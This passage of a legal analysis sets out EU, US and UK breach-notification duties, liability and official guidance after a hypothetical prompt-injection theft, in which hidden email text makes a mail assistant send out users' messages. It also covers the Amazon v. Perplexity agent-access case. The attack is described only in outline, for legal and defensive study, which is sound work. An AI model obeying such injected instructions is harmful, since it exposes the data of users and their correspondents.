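| As soon as possible | No fixed period; starts when Quillpost becomes aware | Notice to affected users | GDPR and CRA |
| Tuesday 1 December, 09:00 | 24 hours after Quillpost becomes aware | Early warning | CRA; NIS2 if it applies |
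| Thursday 3 December, 09:00 | 72 hours after Quillpost becomes aware | Notice to the data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday 3 December, 09:00 | 72 hours after Quillpost becomes aware | Fuller notification | CRA; NIS2 if it applies |
| Thursday 3 December, 15:00 | 72 hours after Quillpost tells the firm | The firm's notice to the data protection authority | GDPR |
| Friday 18 December | 14 days after the new version is available | Final report on the vulnerability | CRA |
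| Sunday 3 January 2027 | One month after the 72-hour notification | Final report on the incident | CRA; NIS2 if it applies |

The hours include nights and weekends. A 1971 EU regulation on counting time excludes the hour in which the event happens, so the strict limits may be 10:00 and 16:00, but relying on this would be unwise. The table omits the AI Act because Quillpost's assistant is not high-risk.

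### People who run an assistant at home

Suppose Dana runs an open-source assistant at home, and an email containing injected instructions makes it send out the family's messages. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so Dana does not have to notify a regulator or the relatives whose messages leaked. Dana is not a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act's duties for users of AI systems do not cover personal, non-professional use.

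The household exemption is narrow. The Court of Justice refused to apply it in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had published details about colleagues on a website, and in 2014 to a home security camera that also filmed a public street. If Dana uses the assistant to manage the allotment association's waiting list or answer customers of a small business, the exemption does not cover that work. Dana or the association may have to notify the regulator of a leak, even though the assistant runs on the family laptop.

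The exemption also applies only to Dana, so a company that provides the model or stores the messages still has duties under the GDPR. If Dana runs everything locally, there may be no company to notify anyone or release a fix, and the relatives may learn of the theft only if Dana tells them.

### Employers

The building firm cannot pass its duties on to Quillpost by buying a finished product. It has to choose a supplier with adequate security, decide which mailboxes the assistant may read and, if the risks are likely to be high, assess them before it starts using the assistant. It should also know in advance whom Quillpost will contact after a breach, because a notice sent to a salesperson on holiday could waste much of the 72 hours.

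The position is less clear when an employee installs OpenClaw without permission and connects it to a work mailbox. The employee may be responsible for any private use of the data. But the employer remains the controller for the company's mail and has to protect it, including against unauthorised software. Once the employer learns of a leak, it would probably have to notify the regulator even though it had not approved the assistant. A written ban on such software would be weak evidence of appropriate security if any employee could still connect an outside app to the mailbox, as one at Vercel did.

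An employer may also have duties under NIS2. If the stolen mail had belonged to a large hospital, the hospital might have had to report the theft as a significant incident, regardless of what Quillpost reported.

### Open-source developers

Under the CRA, an open-source developer's duties depend on how they supply the software. Orrick explains that someone who charges for the software itself is a manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties. Software supplied for free generally does not count as being on the market under the Act. Accepting donations or selling optional support does not change this, unless a donation is in practice the price of access. A developer can become a manufacturer without charging users, for example by using the software to make money from another product, or by requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

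Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), whoever publishes the software and controls its releases is responsible for it, so most of OpenClaw's contributors would have no duties. A free assistant published by a private person is also outside the CRA. If that person also sells a paid version, the CRA covers only the paid version.

Organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use can be *stewards*, which have lighter duties. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the CRA does not allow fines against them. The OpenClaw Foundation could plausibly be a steward, since it maintains the software and is trying to attract large businesses. A company that builds a commercial product on the code, as Microsoft did with Scout, is a manufacturer and must check the open-source parts it uses.

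Stewards will also have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in development. ENISA's publications could confuse them about when this duty starts. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentions it alongside the duty that began for manufacturers in September, but the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says that stewards will use the platform "once applicable". The second wording fits the Act better, because the article on stewards does not apply until December 2027.

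A developer who only publishes code and never receives users' data is normally neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR. This changes if the developer runs a server that stores people's conversations or memories. The AI Act mostly exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans or need to be labelled as AI. The developer of an open model with systemic risk must still protect the model.

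## United States and United Kingdom law, and official guidance on agents

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. A leak there falls under a broad consumer-protection law, separate rules for financial and health data, and the laws of the states where the victims live. Suppose the attack on Quillpost's assistant had hit 3,000 Americans instead, and an engineer had again confirmed it at 09:00 on Monday 30 November 2026. Of the 3,000, 600 work for a building firm and 2,400 are private users, including 1,000 who live in California and 600 who live in New York.

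### Unfair and deceptive security

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2015 ruling against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use this ban against companies with poor data security. The FTC can also act against a foreign company whose practices foreseeably injure people in the United States.

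A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. Quillpost's users could not have avoided the theft, since they saw neither the hidden text nor the request that sent out their mail, and blocking external images would have been a small burden. The FTC would therefore have a good case.

Deception depends on what the company told its customers. If Quillpost had advertised that no outsider could make its assistant reveal a message, the FTC could pursue the company for the false claim even if its security was about average for the industry.

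Section 5 sets no deadline for reporting a breach, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Instead, the agency normally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires a security programme and regular outside assessments. Each violation of the order can cost the company more than $50,000. The order must be specific, and in 2018 another appeals court threw out one against a medical laboratory, LabMD, because it required "reasonable" security without explaining what the company had to do.

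### Financial and health data

The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires financial companies other than banks to control access to customer information, encrypt it and supervise their suppliers. If an outsider obtains unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers, the company has to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering the breach. The rule can cover businesses that process financial data, so it might apply to an assistant that connects to bank accounts and analyses spending. A mail assistant isn't covered merely because some users receive bank statements.

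HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. It would not cover a medical letter in a private user's mailbox. But if a clinic used Quillpost to answer patients, Quillpost would be a contractor under HIPAA and have its own security duties. The clinic would have to notify patients within 60 days of discovering the breach.

A separate FTC rule covers personal health records outside HIPAA, which it defines as electronic records that a person controls and that can draw on several sources. It also sets a 60-day limit for notifying users of a breach. An assistant that combines a fitness tracker's data with medical records seems closer to this definition than one that only reads mail.

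### California and New York

Every US state has a breach-notice law, but unlike the GDPR, these laws don't cover all personal data. California and New York each list the types of information that trigger the duty to notify, including a name combined with a Social Security number or medical information, and an email address combined with the password to an online account. The theft of an email about a divorce might badly harm someone without requiring notice in either state. Quillpost would therefore have to search the stolen text for the listed types, including information about people who had only written to its users.

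Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. Companies may take longer if the police need a delay or if they need time to establish the extent of the breach and restore the system. If more than 500 Californians are affected, the company must send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying residents.

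New York also sets a 30-day limit, but allows a delay only when the police need one. Its law applies even if an outsider only views the listed information, while California's requires that the outsider acquired it or probably did. Companies must also notify New York's attorney general, Department of State and State Police. Financial companies licensed by New York must report many cyber incidents to their regulator within 72 hours.

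Both states also require reasonable security. New York's law gives examples, such as assessing risks in software design, testing key controls and disposing of private information the business no longer needs. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $5,000 per violation.

In California, victims themselves can sue larger businesses, including most companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. If poor security led to the theft of certain unencrypted data, each victim can claim between $107 and $799 without proving a loss. If all 1,000 of Quillpost's Californian users qualified, it would owe them between $107,000 and $799,000. Claims from people who corresponded with those users could increase the total.

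### Companies listed on a stock exchange

Under rules from 2023, an American listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. It may leave out technical details whose release would hinder its response. A theft from 3,000 people might not be material to a large company, though it could be if it showed that millions of other users were vulnerable to the same attack.

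The table gives the deadline for each notice, assuming Quillpost decides on Friday 4 December that the theft is material and notifies Californians on the last permitted day.

| Last date | What is due | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 December 2026 | Disclosure to investors | Quillpost is an American listed company |
| Wednesday 30 December | Notice to people in California and New York | The thief took listed types of data |
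| Wednesday 30 December | Notice to the FTC | Quillpost is a financial company and at least 500 consumers are affected |
| Thursday 14 January 2027 | Sample notice to California's attorney general | More than 500 Californians are affected |
| Friday 29 January | Notice to users or patients | A federal health rule covers the data |

EU law would have required Quillpost to send the authorities an early warning by the next morning, but most American victims could wait until the end of December to hear of the theft.

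### What a contract can shift

State laws generally require the business that owns the data to notify the victims. Quillpost is that business for its private users' data. It only holds the building firm's mail, so it has to tell the firm immediately, and the firm notifies the people affected. The company that rents Quillpost its model probably doesn't have to notify anyone if nobody broke into its own systems. Dana, who uses an assistant only for family mail, doesn't have to notify anyone either, but a sole trader who keeps customers' details can have the same duties as a company.

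The building firm and Quillpost can agree on who writes and pays for the letters and how many hours Quillpost has to report a breach. They can also cap what Quillpost owes. If the firm pays $20 a month for each of 600 employees, a cap of one year's fees is $144,000, which might not cover the legal bills. These terms divide the cost between the two companies but don't bind the FTC or the victims.

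Consumer terms can make it harder for a victim to bring a claim, for example by requiring private arbitration and barring group lawsuits. California voids terms that waive the privacy rights it grants, but federal law often still lets a company require arbitration.

### Few cases so far

American regulators have acted against makers of assistants and other home devices, but over older kinds of privacy and security failures. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million for keeping children's Alexa voice recordings and undermining parents' requests to delete them. Amazon's camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million that year after employees watched customers' private videos and hackers took over accounts. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, partly over a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment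 details.

In 2025, thieves stole data from many Salesforce customers by using stolen tokens and deceiving employees, including in the Drift breach. People whose data was stolen sued Salesforce in a federal court in California. None of these matters tested whether a company acts unreasonably when it fails to contain a prompt injection, so the analysis of Quillpost rests on general principles.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

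The best-known American lawsuit over a personal assistant concerns a different issue, who counts as entering an account when an agent does it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025 on behalf of Amazon, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop its Comet agents from "covertly" entering Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law.

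Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a website can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district judge became the first to apply this rule to AI agents and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts. The judge found that Comet entered "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

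On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the person using the assistant does the accessing, while the assistant is a tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind the ruling. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others stated in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the judges found that this matched both companies' accounts.

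The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had filed a brief against that reading, and the institute welcomed the outcome in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

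According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the ruling could protect AI developers. The ruling is narrow, however, and does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. The judges limited it to "access" under the hacking laws on the facts before them, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users.

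The reasoning may not protect an agent that browses from its maker's servers, as some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products can. The maker's own computers then contact the website, and a court might conclude that the maker is accessing it. The ruling also does not make the data safer. Screenshots of a customer's account still go to Perplexity, so a break-in there could expose them, even though Perplexity never accessed Amazon in the legal sense.

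The judges also did not consider a hijacked agent. If the assistant is only a tool, a stranger who uses hidden text to make it open Dana's mailbox seems to be the person accessing the mailbox, without Dana's permission. That would be a sensible result, but the judges did not decide it.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, the finding on access could be open to challenge again.

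Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before, complaining that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. If this is true, an injected instruction could not make the model reveal a password, but it might still make Muse use one.

### The United Kingdom

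The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the duties of controllers and processors are nearly the same as in Quillpost's Belgian case. If some of the 3,000 victims lived in the UK, Quillpost would also have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) within 72 hours, by 09:00 on Thursday 3 December, even if it had already reported to the Belgian authority. Fines can reach £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for poor security or late notice, and £17.5 million or 4% for violating the basic principles, whichever is higher in each case. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some rules on automated decisions but kept the 72-hour limit.

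Suppliers can be fined as well as their customers. In March 2025 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million over a ransomware attack that began with a customer account lacking multi-factor authentication. Advanced processed data for other organisations, including the National Health Service, and the fine was the ICO's first against a data processor.

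In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, which is not formal guidance, the ICO says that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. It warns about companies defining an agent's purpose so broadly that the agent can collect almost anything, and about how much information personal assistants concentrate in one place. The first warning could apply to a mail assistant with permission to search ten years of messages "to help the user".

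UK law has no close equivalent of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 sets basic security rules for connected devices, so it would cover a smart speaker with a built-in assistant but not Quillpost's app. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate organisations rather than products. As introduced, it would extend existing rules to data centres and to many companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. They would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The provider of an ordinary consumer assistant would probably fall outside those categories, but a company that ran assistants inside its customers' networks might be covered.

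The wording of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits a hijacked assistant better than that of the American hacking law. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Someone who sends hidden instructions to Dana's assistant to read Dana's mail appears to do this, whether or not the assistant is a tool.

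### The joint guidance of May 2026

The laws leave companies to work out what "reasonable" and "appropriate" security mean. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published advice on what such security means for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks into five categories.

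- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than its job needs, as when an email assistant can write to any inbox.
- **Design and configuration.** The set-up is insecure from the start. A system might check permissions only when the agent starts, then keep acting on them after they should have ended.
- **Behaviour.** The agent does something its owner did not intend, either by itself or because an attacker has manipulated it with a prompt injection.
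- **Structure.** A fault or malicious tool in one part of a connected system affects the rest.
- **Accountability.** Nobody can reconstruct which agent, tool or person caused an action.

A theft can involve several categories at once. In the Cline case, an injection changed an agent's behaviour, and a structural weakness, the shared cache, then exposed a token that the agent had no permission to read.

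Much of the advice matches defences that researchers have tested. The agencies say organisations should give an agent the least access its task requires, replace permanent keys with temporary ones and keep a list of approved tools. People should approve actions that are hard to reverse, including sending data out of the network, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations' policies should also state who is legally accountable for an agent. CISA (2026), one of the six agencies, emphasised in its announcement that agents should not have broad access to sensitive data.

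The agencies' strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out most of what companies buy a mail assistant for, since an employee's mailbox nearly always contains something sensitive. A company could reasonably start with a shared inbox for delivery times and add other mail later, which fits the agencies' advice to expand access in stages. But the agencies give no criterion for when a task stops being low-risk. They also concede that gaps in current testing make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", so a company can't rely on testing to find out whether it is ready for the next stage.

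The UK's NCSC later published more advice. DIGIT reports that the agency warned against relying only on the safeguards built into AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the agency's recommendation to "start small" and plan for failure. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes that the advice is for small organisations as well as large ones. None of it is written for someone like Dana, who has no security team to carry it out.

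### Standards still in preparation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that many companies follow voluntarily. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 its centre CAISI, which had run the agent-hijacking test a year earlier, asked the public how to secure agents. In February CAISI started a programme on agent standards, and NIST published a paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. Good standards would make it easier to give an assistant its own narrow permission instead of a copy of its user's access.

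In September 2026, the White House agreed a separate set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. On 3 December it announced dates for implementing them, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, nobody can rely on the audits to check how well a company protects its customers' data. For example, an audit of whether a model could help build a weapon might not examine what an assistant can send out of a mailbox. The six companies do not include Microsoft or Perplexity, whose assistants researchers have attacked repeatedly, and a company of Quillpost's size would not be affected.

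### How advice becomes evidence

Non-binding guidance can still influence a court. In the Wyndham case, the company argued that it had no fair warning of what the FTC expected. The judges pointed out that the FTC's published guidebook on data security recommended measures that Wyndham had allegedly neglected. Similarly, a lawyer for Quillpost's victims could show that six agencies from five countries had warned about prompt injection seven months before the theft and had recommended checks on data leaving the network.

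Following recognised advice can also protect a company. In Ohio, a business has a defence against some lawsuits over a breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Texas has a narrower version that shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages. Quillpost is small enough to qualify, but it would need to have had the programme in place when the theft happened.

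The joint guidance is weaker evidence than a standard with precise requirements. It carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice, and it has so many recommendations that almost any company will have missed some. A court would probably give more weight to a cheap, specific measure that would have stopped the attack than to a general duty to monitor agents. It would help Quillpost only a little to show that its competitors were no more careful. In a 1932 case, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs at the time had none either.

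A public promise can create a duty where the advice alone does not. If one of the six companies told customers that independent auditors had checked how it protects their data when they had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.
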